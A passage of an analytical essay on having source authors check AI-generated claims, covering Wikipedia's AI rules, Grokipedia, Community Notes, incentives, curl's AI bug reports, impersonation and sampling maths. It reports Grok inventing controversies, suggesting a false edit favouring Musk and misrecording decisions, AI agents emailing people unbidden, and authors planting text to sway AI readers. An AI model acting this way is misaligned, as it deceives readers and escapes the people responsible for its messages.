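Wikipedia's editors have decided they don't want machine-written articles, even accurate ones. Their first concern was speed, because deleting an article normally takes about a week of discussion, while a chatbot can write one in seconds. One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, said the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". In August 2025 the editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an unreviewed AI-generated article without discussion. The signs that justify deletion include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, references that don't exist, and DOIs that lead to unrelated papers.

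Wikipedia editors adopted a stronger guideline on 20 March 2026. The previous one had only banned using language models to write new articles from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the new guideline also covers existing articles and had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. One editor told 404 Media that reports about AI text had been overwhelming the volunteers (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

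Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule, which has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and, under separate guidance, to translate articles from other language editions. The rule warns that even when copyediting, a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. Each language edition sets its own policy, and Dataconomy reports that the Spanish one bans language models without exceptions.

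An AI synthesis therefore cannot appear on English Wikipedia. Another site could copy Wikipedia's rules, but it would also need volunteers, and Wikipedia's volunteers have just shown that they are willing to check little AI text.

### A chatbot as the only editor

Grokipedia has almost no human editors. A reader highlights a passage, proposes a change and adds sources, and Grok approves or rejects it with a written explanation. Grok also proposes changes itself. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), it was making more than three quarters of all suggestions by early 2026, and it accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. The day after the US government released a batch of the Epstein files that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding a statement to his entry that the files had never mentioned him.

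Grok invented several controversies in an article about the journalist Charlie Savage. One was that a National Review writer had accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how a volunteer sent Grok Savage's blog post about the errors and asked for corrections. Grok refused, replying that the request was too vague and that the post was a self-published source from someone with a motive to counter criticism.

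This is close to what Wikipedia's administrator told Roth, but Savage's position was worse because he had to prove that something had never happened, whereas Roth could describe the true origin of his novel. Newspapers don't usually report that an article does not exist. On Wikipedia, Savage could have relied on the rule that whoever wants a statement in an article must find a source for it. The volunteer tried again, challenging only the one accusation, and added a Justice Department press release that dated the plea agreement to 19 August, two weeks after the supposed complaint about it. Grok deleted the passage, this time calling the same blog post "reliable" because it came from the subject of the article.

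Savage eventually got most of the false claims fixed or removed. But he had to find an argument that Grok would accept, and Grok gave opposite assessments of the same evidence within a few days. A source author correcting one wrong sentence would need similar patience.

Grokipedia initially reviewed suggested edits quickly, with a median of about three minutes per decision in the first few months, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). Decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including one to add that SpaceX had gone public, and the company had given no explanation. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was processing suggestions again, so a correction sent in early May had waited nearly five months. IT之家's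 *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a redesigned version a day later. The three-minute median is accurate for the early suggestions but a poor guide to how long an author should expect to wait.

The public record also became unreliable. In March Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia, and many suggestions lost the passages they were attached to. The log then changed the status of suggestions from accepted to "rejected", although some of the changes were still in the text. Wikipedia's page histories keep every version, so a later rewrite cannot alter the record of an earlier decision.

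Wikipedia and Grokipedia both depend on what people choose to correct. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared 845 pages that people had edited on both sites in the first weeks after Grokipedia opened to suggestions. Wikipedia's contributors concentrated on pages in the news, while Grokipedia's concentrated on Musk, his companies, Hitler, Putin and long-running controversies such as climate change. A misreported trial in an AI-written review would be unlikely to attract either group.

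### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on Musk's social network X, also lets users correct what others have written, but it doesn't let them change the post. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, the software models each rating as a sum:

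rating = m + g + h + v × s

Here m is the average rating, g is how generous the rater is, h is how helpful the note is, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The software estimates all of these from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The product v × s accounts for the approval a note gets from people who share its slant, so h leaves that approval out. A note normally needs an h of at least 0.40 to appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) also uses h to compare notes by people and AI systems.

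Suppose two camps have viewpoints of 1 and −1, and m + g is 0.2 for everyone. The first note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first camp and 0.1 from the second, which gives it an h of 0.3. The second note gets 0.8 from both, which gives it an h of 0.6. If nine in ten raters belong to the first camp, the first note has the higher average (0.82 against 0.80), but only the second appears. The real system also pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to appear.

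Researchers have measured this system's delays more thoroughly than those of any publisher's correction route. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes eventually rated helpful reached that status a median of 6.2 hours after being written. The first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours from the time of the post, and the mean was 65.7 hours because some took very long. Even the mean is shorter than the weeks Williams-Hoffman needed to correct one number.

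*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent of a sample of about 30,000 notes on health never received enough votes for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that only 10.1 percent of health-related notes were ever rated helpful. The median times leave out all the notes that never reached a verdict, just as Grokipedia's three-minute figure leaves out the suggestions that were stuck.

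AI systems now write some Community Notes, and people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that discards some of its own drafts. A rating of one of its notes had a 29 percent chance of going to a note that ended up helpful, compared with 17 percent for notes by top writers. This difference matters because ratings are scarce, as authors' time is in a consultation. People still add a lot, since 41 percent of the posts with a helpful note had no helpful note by an AI system.

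The rule would be useful for claims about disputed research, where an author may approve a flattering sentence and a rival may reject a fair one. If both accept the same wording, it is probably fair. But the software can only work out the viewpoints of raters who have rated many notes, and most source authors would judge one or two claims. Whoever runs the check would have to find the rival another way, such as by searching for published criticism of the paper. That is too much work for a routine sentence, and two rivals can still overlook the same wrong number.

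### Letting authors edit ACM's summaries

Nelson suggested to the board of ACM's Digital Library that it allow wiki-style editing of the AI summaries, perhaps only by logged-in authors. This would reverse Wikipedia's approach, under which an author with a stake in the text should ask someone else to make the change. The reversal is easier to defend here than in an encyclopedia because a summary on a paper's own page has only one source, which readers can open from that page, and people already accept that authors write their own abstracts.

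An author could correct a wrong number without the risks of reprocessing the whole summary. But readers should be able to see what the author changed. Otherwise an author could make a sentence more flattering and it would still be labelled "AI-generated", so readers might assume it was neutral. A public edit history would solve this, and would also help if two co-authors kept undoing each other's changes.

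Open editing would let authors who find an error fix it faster than they could with a feedback button, but it would not help them notice errors. ACM would still have to write to authors to get many more corrections.

Author-only editing also fails when authors can no longer be reached, a problem Nelson himself raises. If the only author of a 1961 paper has died, nobody may correct its summary, even if other specialists can see the mistake. ACM could let other logged-in researchers propose a change to such a summary, citing the page of the paper that supports it, and have a second researcher approve it. ACM should label each summary as unchecked until someone has checked it.

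Nelson also wonders whether editing could be a premium feature. That would be a mistake, because authors at institutions without a subscription couldn't correct a text about their own work. His other proposal, to offer several summaries of each paper for different audiences, makes sense for readers, but authors would have more to check, and a correction to one summary would have to be made in the others. ACM would also need to keep authors' corrections when it generates new summaries, or old mistakes could return.

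## What authors gain, and how the process is abused

Authors work for free when they answer an email about a claim, correct a publisher's summary or edit a wiki page. Suppose an AI-written review describes a drug trial in teenagers as a trial in adults, and the trial's author spends ten minutes correcting the error. Doctors who read the corrected sentence benefit, as does the company that sells the AI system. The author gets an accurate mention in a review that few colleagues may ever read.

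Those ten minutes still cost someone money. In *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation*, Peter Karp, who works on the biological databases EcoCyc and MetaCyc, calls moving work from curators to authors a "shell game", because authors draw salaries too and lose time in the laboratory. His team had expected authors to find it easier to review a finished entry than to write one. But when the team asked authors whose papers it had already curated for such a review, so few answered that it gave up. A consultation is much the same request, so keeping the task short won't be enough to get authors to respond.

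Authors have selfish reasons to answer. Williams-Hoffman had one, since a study with three measurements would have looked worthless. But exaggerating a study's result does its author little harm, at least at first. Authors who follow their own interests will therefore report more of the errors that hurt them than of those that flatter them, such as most overgeneralisations.

### Credit for answering

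UniProt, a large protein database, shows the ORCID of everyone who contributes information from a paper. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report 3,967 such submissions, which drew on 1,744 papers and updated 3,504 proteins. A curator reviewed every submission. UniProt had no comparison group of people who weren't offered credit, so it is unknown how many contributors would have helped without it. The team is now exploring whether language models could draft entries that UniProt would send to the papers' authors for review. This would effectively be a consultation, and UniProt could use it to test the value of credit by offering credit to a randomly chosen half of the authors.

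A line on a database page counts for little when a researcher applies for a job. Raciti, Yook and colleagues (2018), in *Micropublication*, offer a reward closer to the usual one. An author enters a single experimental result in a structured form, and if it passes expert review, it becomes a short publication with its own DOI. Unpublished results are plentiful, since 34 percent of the worm papers they searched contained the word "unpublished".

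A micropublication would suit an author whose answer includes something the paper left out, such as a control experiment that explains why a finding has limits. The AI synthesis could then cite a reviewed source instead of a private email, and Wikipedia's editors could use that source too. A micropublication would be far too elaborate for an answer that only confirms the claim.

Credit based on the number of answers rewards the authors who read least. If a careful answer takes ten minutes and clicking "yes" takes ten seconds, a careless author earns credit sixty times as fast. Spot checks won't easily expose this, because when 10 percent of claims are wrong, someone who approves everything is still right 90 percent of the time.

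Test claims with a planted error catch more of this behaviour, but slowly. If each claim has a chance q of being a planted error, an author who approves all of n claims avoids every trap with this probability:

chance of escaping = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the share of claims with planted errors, is 10 percent, an author who approves two claims without checking them goes undetected 81 percent of the time. It takes 22 claims to bring that chance below 10 percent, and most source authors will judge only one or two. Planted errors can therefore show whether credit makes authors as a group more careless, but they will seldom identify which authors are careless. Giving credit only for answers that point to a passage in the paper is safer, whether the author approves or rejects the claim.

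### Payment

Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes how the ERROR programme at the University of Bern has tried paying both authors and reviewers. ERROR picks highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and asks the authors for permission to examine their data and code. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs. The authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying material, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The university provided 250,000 francs for 100 papers.

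By August 2024, only 17 of the 134 selected papers had their authors' agreement, and few of the other authors had replied. Those who agree have to hand over their files and accept a public report, so the low number doesn't show that authors would refuse to judge a sentence for money. Malte Elson, who leads the programme, told Pesquisa FAPESP that authors gain a report they can show as proof that someone checked their work. Some authors worried that bad results would hurt their reputation.

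Jan Wessel was the first author to go through the process, which found only minor errors. He then wrote a simulation that estimated a 96 percent chance of at least one undiscovered error in his data. He is probably more relaxed about his own mistakes than most of the 134.

In ERROR, a reviewer earns more by finding a serious error, and the author earns more if the reviewer doesn't find one. A source author who judges an AI-generated claim has no opponent with the opposite interest. If authors receive a flat fee, the quickest way to earn it is to approve the claim. If they receive a bonus for each error, they have a reason to invent objections, so an independent reader, who also costs money, would have to confirm each one before the bonus was paid. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues want to estimate whether paid error detection is worth its price, including the cost of later grants that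 build on flawed research. A similar estimate for AI syntheses would have to count the decisions that readers base on wrong claims.

Small fees may not be worth the trouble. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for peer review* (2018), a writer recalls that the Company of Biologists once paid its reviewers $25 but stopped at their request because the money wasn't worth the paperwork. Larger fees help somewhat. A Peer Review Congress abstract describes a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and offering nothing. In the published results, the offer raised the share of invitations that led to a completed review from about 42 to about 50 percent.

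That improvement costs about $1,600 per additional review, because for every 100 invitations the journal pays for 50 reviews and gets only eight more than it would have had for free. Payment makes more sense for authors who would otherwise be unable to help. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, argues in *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* that unpaid reviewing suits tenured professors and leaves out everyone else. A former PhD student who now works outside research may know more about an experiment than the professor listed last on the paper, but has no professional reason to answer.

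### Duties

Journals have more power over authors than databases or AI companies do, at least until they accept a paper. TAIR gets its entries partly because plant journals ask authors to supply them. A journal could go further and make authors promise to answer questions about their paper for, say, five years.

Karp expects that authors forced to curate would take shortcuts and enter as little as possible. Authors forced to check a claim would probably give a quick "yes", which does more harm than silence because it looks like a confirmation. Journals also can't compel someone who has left research. Any duty should fall on the company that earns money from the synthesis. It could pay independent readers to check claims when authors don't answer, and its customers could require it to publish how many claims nobody has checked.

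### What happened at curl

Payment can also attract people who have nothing useful to report. The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data between computers and has perhaps thirty billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and printers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it with a small team. In 2019 the project began paying outsiders to find security flaws, and by the time the payments ended it had spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws.

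In 2025 the team received a flood of AI-written reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) analyzes one that blamed a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. Fewer than one in 20 reports that year identified a real vulnerability. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which worked a little. On 1 February 2026 the project closed the paid scheme.

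The reports then got much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, invented flaws had stopped being a problem and 15 to 16 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before the flood. Ending the payments may have helped by driving some people away, but maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI models probably explain most of the change.

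Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. In May it received more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. The maintainers took no reports in July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that they went back to the work they enjoyed and that the break was possibly their best decision in a long while. By mid-October they were receiving about ten reports a day, according to his weekly letter of 24 October. The project responded by making all reports of minor flaws public so that others could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he explains that every key maintainer felt overloaded and that the public process would spread the work among more people without reducing the work per report.

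Even reports the team had asked for came in bulk. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic and on 5 November received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but that the service labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities.

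An author's willingness to answer is a shared resource in the same way. An AI company loses almost nothing by sending one more question, but that question makes the author a little less patient with every other sender. More accurate questions won't solve this, since Stenberg found that good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but checking a plausible report can take hours or days.

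Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that curl's maintainers can't ignore the reports they receive, because missing a real flaw would put users at risk. A researcher who receives ten emails a day about sentences in AI-written reviews, however, can filter them out. Curl's maintainers came close to burning out, but overused source authors would probably stop replying, to careful senders as well as careless ones.

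Some of curl's defences would transfer well. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, and senders could be limited to two unanswered questions per author. Authors could also set a pause, as curl's maintainers did in July. Curl gets many duplicates because different people run the same tools, and AI companies would similarly ask a trial's author the same question about a dose. A shared public record of answers, which every sender has to search first, would prevent most of those emails. These measures would do little harm to honest newcomers, although a small publisher with several urgent questions about one paper would have to choose which to ask first.

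### Emails from AI agents

AI agents already write to researchers without anyone approving each message. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, reports that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received "A note from an unusual reader" in late February with questions about one of his recent papers. After Shevlin posted about it, more AI agents that had come across the post soon emailed him their own questions. According to Fast Company Middle East, the person responsible, Alexander Yue, took most of a month to come forward. Yue, a Stanford student, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and let it decide what to do.

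Other recipients have objected to emails from AI agents. On Christmas Day 2025, a group of agents run by the nonprofit Sage had the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, was furious to receive a thank-you note, which the programmer Simon Willison traced to this project. According to the news site It's FOSS, the agents had sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, and began building an opt-in system after complaints. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* describes an agent that sent six emails within a minute.

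Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5, emailed the AI researcher Cameron Berg about a paper he had published a few months earlier. The emails to Shevlin and Berg looked much like what a source author would get from an automated consultation, although none of these agents was checking a claim for accuracy.

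The security expert Bruce Schneier received a more open message in September 2026, which he presents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The message described its sender as an autonomous instance of Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. One of the sender's rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity. This rule prevents one kind of deception but leaves the recipient with nobody to complain to. An email to a source author should name a person who will read the reply and can stop the next message.

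### Impersonating an author

Journals have already encountered false identities in peer review. In 2012 an editor noticed that reviews of papers by Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean plant researcher, kept coming back within 24 hours. Moon had suggested the reviewers himself and supplied email addresses that led to him or his colleagues. The publisher retracted 28 of his papers. The practice is common enough that *Nothing but the Truth* (Oransky and Allen, 2026) mentions reviewing one's own manuscript alongside falsifying data. Micropublications have the same weakness, since their editors find some reviewers through authors' suggestions.

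A consultation is harder to fake than a review because the sender chooses the address. A private link sent to the address printed in the paper will reach either the author or nobody. The risk comes when the author has moved, because the sender may search the web for a new address and an impostor could have posted a false one. A company that wants a favorable sentence about its product would have a motive to do this, as would anyone hoping to collect a fee.

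A convincing answer doesn't prove who wrote it. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, describes how someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams offered editors at *Nature* and *Science* stories on subjects she covers. *Science* published one and paid for it. Someone posing as a paper's author can use a language model to discuss a trial's methods just as fluently.

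The simplest defence is to accept only institutional email addresses, as ACM does, but that excludes honest people such as researchers between jobs and former students who did the experiments. An ORCID is a partial substitute. UniProt treats the link to a contributor's ORCID page as validation of their expertise, but anyone can register an ORCID under any name. It therefore identifies an author only if the publisher attached it to the paper at publication. ORCID started in 2012, so most older papers don't have one attached. For those, a co-author or former department could confirm the author's new address.

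Senders may be tempted to trust people they already know. Cutts expects this reaction from editors and fears that it will shut out new writers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) finds preliminary evidence that software companies that pay for reports of security flaws give different verdicts on nearly identical reports, with slightly better results for people with higher reputations. Senders should use an author's record of past answers to speed up an identity check, but not to decide whether an objection is right.

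### Demands for praise and citations

Some people use any power they have over a text to promote themselves. In 2020 the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* revealed that the biophysicist Kuo-Chen Chou, while editing dozens of papers, had asked their authors to cite long lists of his publications, sometimes more than 50. He had also suggested that they name his algorithm in their titles. The journal removed him from its board.

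A source author has less power than an editor, but could still refuse to approve a claim unless it calls the paper "landmark" or adds three more references. The sign of this abuse is a correction that adds praise or citations without pointing to an error. Senders can ask for corrections and suggested additions in separate boxes, and let someone else decide whether to accept the additions. They can also count how often an author suggests citing their own papers.

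An outright ban on self-citation would exclude useful suggestions. Mariana Figueiro had better papers to offer than the one the "Make America Healthy Again" commission misused, and specialists in a narrow field have often written most of the relevant literature. It is enough for someone to read each suggested paper and check that it supports the sentence.

### Complaints and lawsuits

An author who can't get a fair criticism changed may try to have it removed. In 2014 the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued anonymous commenters on PubPeer, saying that their remarks about images in his papers had cost him a job offer. His lawyers demanded the commenters' names. In December 2016 a Michigan appeals court ruled that they could stay anonymous.

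In August 2023 Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School sued Harvard and the three researchers behind the blog Data Colada for at least $25 million. The researchers had presented evidence of altered data in four of her papers. They needed a public fundraiser, which raised more than $370,000, to help pay for their defence. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims 13 months after she sued, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

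A company that hosts hundreds of thousands of AI summaries would not fight like that over one sentence. It loses nothing by deleting the sentence, and no reader will notice that a failed replication is missing. A threat could therefore work far better against such a company than against a blogger with a reputation to protect.

Publishers can set a rule in advance that a critical claim stays, with the author's reply next to it, if they can show the passage that supports it. Otherwise they remove it at once, whether or not the author mentions a lawyer. Because the burden of proof is on the publisher, an honest author in Charlie Savage's position would not have to prove that something never happened. Publishers should also log removals that follow legal demands. The rule has a drawback for an author whose paper contains an honest mistake, because a true but embarrassing sentence will stay online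 even if they ask for its removal.

### Hidden payments

In 2015 Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts from a single covert operation, known as Orangemoody, and deleted 210 articles. The people behind it approached businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected and offered to get them published for a fee. Some businesses then had to pay about $30 a month to "protect" the page. Editors identified the accounts from technical traces and a shared editing pattern.

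No such ring appears to have targeted source authors yet, but a drug company would find it cheaper to pay one trialist to approve "safe and effective" than to run 381 accounts. Because a single approval leaves no pattern to detect, senders have to ask the author whether anyone with an interest in the claim pays them. Senders can then compare the reply with public records, and software is already good at such comparisons. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies* (2026) reports on a tool that searched publication data for past collaborations between authors and the editors who handled their papers. The tool found more than 10,000 papers from two publishers that broke the journals' own rules.

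A match is only a reason to look more closely. Companies fund many good trials, and in a small field nearly everyone has published with everyone else. If a link to a sponsor disqualified an author, there might be nobody left who knows the trial. A second reader without the link can check the flattering claims. The author's objections to those claims are still as credible as anyone's.

### Replies that nobody wrote

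In *my bot pen pal*, Jones (2026), who writes a newsletter for readers of *Nature*, reports that her longest and most thoughtful replies came from someone called Hector and arrived within seconds. She looked up the address and found that it belonged to a service whose AI agents answer email. Source authors with full inboxes could easily use such a service, and then one AI system would be checking another's work under a scientist's name.

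Inside Higher Ed's *AI likely driving surge in letters to the editor* describes a letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* received two days after publishing a study of ivermectin against malaria. The letter cited papers that supposedly refuted the study. Matthew Rudd, one of the study's authors, recognised them as his co-author's work, and they did not refute it. Some authors have also planted text in their papers to influence AI systems that read them, which is another reason to want a human answer.

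Speed alone is a poor test of whether a reply is genuine. Joanne McKenzie knew without looking that her review hadn't covered psychotherapy, and an honest author like her may answer within a minute. A reply that arrives before anyone has opened the page with the claim is much more suspicious. Asking for the supporting passage stops lazy automatic "yes" replies, though a good language model can find the passage too.

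Curl's experience suggests that when money is at stake, people will soon stop answering a question about AI use honestly. Authors have less reason to lie when there is no fee, and the sender should ask whether they made the judgement themselves. Many researchers use a language model to improve their English, and a ban would mainly punish those whose first language isn't English. For a claim that could affect how doctors treat patients, the sender can offer a short phone call, or a written exchange as an equal alternative for authors who would find a call difficult.

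## How many claims authors could check

Even if every reply is honest, there may be too few of them. How much source authors could check in a year depends on how many claims an AI system produces (C), how many source authors the sender can reach (A), how many questions each would tolerate (t) and what share of the questions they answer (r). If the questions spread evenly over the authors, then:

share of claims checked = r × min(1, A × t / C)

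Here A × t is the total number of questions authors would put up with. The sender asks about each claim only once, so the share can't exceed the response rate, however patient the authors are.

Nobody seems to have measured t. In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) asked authors about their own papers and deliberately kept to an average of 2.8 questions each. The examples below assume five questions per author per year and a response rate of 25 percent, a little below WormBase's latest rate.

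### From one report to a worldwide service

An AI-written research report might make 200 claims based on the work of 150 authors. These authors would tolerate 750 questions in total, so the sender could ask about every claim and would get 50 answers.

SciSummary, for example, is processing 300,000 papers for the publisher ACM. Suppose each summary makes five claims and ACM can reach 150,000 authors. In the first year, ACM can ask about half of the 1.5 million claims and get answers for one in eight. It can ask about the other half in the second year, unless staff reprocess the summaries and have to start again. ACM could instead send each summary as a single question and finish within a year, but an author would then have to judge five claims at once and might miss a wrong one.

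The number of claims is harder to estimate for a widely used AI service. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7 percent of people said they used AI assistants for news every week. Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users and the same share of them ask one question about research each week. If each answer contains three claims from papers, the service produces almost 1.1 billion claims a year. Suppose also that five million researchers worldwide could be contacted.

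| | Research report | Publisher's library | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (C) | 200 | 1.5 million | 1.09 billion |
| Authors within reach (A) | 150 | 150,000 | 5 million |
| Questions they would tolerate (A × t) | 750 | 750,000 | 25 million |
| Answers at a 25 percent response rate | 50 | 187,500 | 6.25 million |
| Share of claims checked in the first year | 25% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At ten minutes each, the 6.25 million answers would take authors about a million hours, which is roughly what 600 people work in a year. To ask about every claim, the service would have to send each of the five million researchers four questions a week. The inputs are rough, but even if the service produced a tenth as many claims, authors would check less than 6 percent of them.

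For the single report, the number of claims checked depends only on the response rate, because the authors would tolerate more questions than there are claims. At the 75 percent that Gupta and Pruthi achieved, authors would check 150 of the 200 claims. At the 2 percent in the citation survey by Wakeling and colleagues, they would check four. For PeerQA, Baumgärtner and colleagues prepared 12,546 questions and got answers to 579, or 4.6 percent. At that rate, authors would check nine claims.

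For the AI service, the number of claims matters most. With a billion claims, doubling either the response rate or the number of claims each author is willing to check would raise the share checked only from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. No reward or better-worded email would get most of them checked.

### Popular papers

The formula assumes that the questions spread evenly, but a few papers attract a large share of citations. Suppose that five of the report's 150 authors wrote the papers behind 11 claims each, and the other 145 authors are behind one claim each. The sender can put only 25 of the 55 questions to the five, which leaves 170 questions in all and about 42 answers instead of 50. In general, if the papers of author i support c(i) claims:

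share of claims checked = r × [min(c(1), t) + min(c(2), t) + … + min(c(A), t)] / C

For the AI service, concentrating the claims among fewer authors barely changes how many get checked, because almost every author is already at the limit, but it does change which ones. If half of the claims come from the work of 1 percent of the authors (50,000 people), each of them has nearly 11,000 claims a year to check. They would check about one in 8,700 of these, while the remaining authors would check one in 88 of theirs. The claims that the service repeats most often would therefore be the least likely to be checked. Every other AI company would also want to write to the same 50,000 people.

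### Auditing a sample

A sender who only wants to know how often an AI system is wrong needs far fewer answers. For a random sample, the number is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Estimating an error rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points takes 385 answers, which means sending 1,540 queries at a 25 percent response rate.

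This formula does not depend on the total number of claims, so 385 answers are enough even for the service with a billion claims. The report with 200 claims would still need 132 answers after a correction for its size, far more than the 50 it would get. Sampling therefore works best when there are too many claims to check them all. If the sender wants more detail, the number of answers needed rises quickly. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, and separate estimates for ten fields of research take ten times as many.

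The estimate also includes the authors' own mistakes. In an earlier example, authors objected to 90 percent of wrong claims and 15 percent of faithful ones. If 10 percent of claims are wrong, these authors object to 22.5 percent, and an audit that takes their objections at face value more than doubles the error rate. Test claims with known answers allow a correction. If s is the share of wrong test claims that authors object to, and f is the share of faithful ones, then:

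error rate = (share of claims objected to − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 10 percent. The correction widens the margin of error for 385 answers from 3 to about 5.6 points, and the margin is wider still if the sender knows s and f only roughly.

### The authors who do not answer

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for the possibility that authors who answer have seen different claims from those who don't. Suppose authors answer 385 of the 1,540 queries and report errors in 10 percent of these claims. The other 1,155 claims could all be right or all be wrong. The error rate over all 1,540 therefore lies somewhere between these limits:

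lowest = r × p = 0.25 × 10% = 2.5%

highest = r × p + (1 − r) = 2.5% + 75% = 77.5%

Both extremes are implausible, but the replies alone cannot rule them out. The gap between the limits is always 1 − r, so sending ten times as many emails would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. Even PomBase's 57 percent response rate would leave a gap of 43 percentage points.

The same effort would be better spent pursuing a random sample of the unanswered queries much harder. Suppose the sender picks 200 of the 1,155, looks for new addresses, phones people and tries co-authors, and gets answers to 160. If authors report an error in 15 percent of these, between 12 and 32 percent of the 200 claims are wrong, depending on how many of the other 40 are wrong. Over all 1,540 queries, the range is now 11.5 to 26.5 percent, apart from sampling error.

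Independent readers can check the last 40 claims against the papers. If they also find errors in 15 percent, the estimate for all the queries is 13.75 percent, give or take about four points. Based on the first replies alone, the estimate would have been 10 percent. Readers may judge differently from authors, so the sender should also give readers some claims that authors have already answered and compare the verdicts.

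The random choice is essential because pursuing only the authors who are easiest to find would repeat the bias the follow-up is meant to correct.

### Broadcasters judge answers about the news

The EBU's study is the largest recent example of sources judging how AI systems represent their work, and almost all of those asked responded. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

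They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of Copilot, the next worst.

One case shows why it helps to ask the source. Someone at Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a Radio France segment as evidence, but the evaluator recognised it as satire. A reader who didn't know the programme could have checked every word against the recording and still missed the satire.

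Of 2,760 possible answers, the journalists rated 2,709. Some of the other 51 were refusals or answers that a broadcaster had failed to generate. Even if all 51 counted as unrated, the result would lie between 44 and 46 percent. The broadcasters got nearly all the answers rated because they assigned their own staff to do it instead of emailing individual reporters and hoping for a reply. A university could similarly give a few researchers paid time to judge a sample of claims about its papers.

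The 45 percent is still not an error rate for news answers in general, because the EBU's team chose the questions. For "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 48 percent of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent for a question about how many countries would host the World Cup. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers, and the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how their content is used.

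The assistants were also improving. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a smaller test a few months earlier to 37 percent in the later one. The models behind the 2025 answers are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to today's assistants. An audit of scientific claims would also need repeating as models change.

### Asking once and using the answer many times

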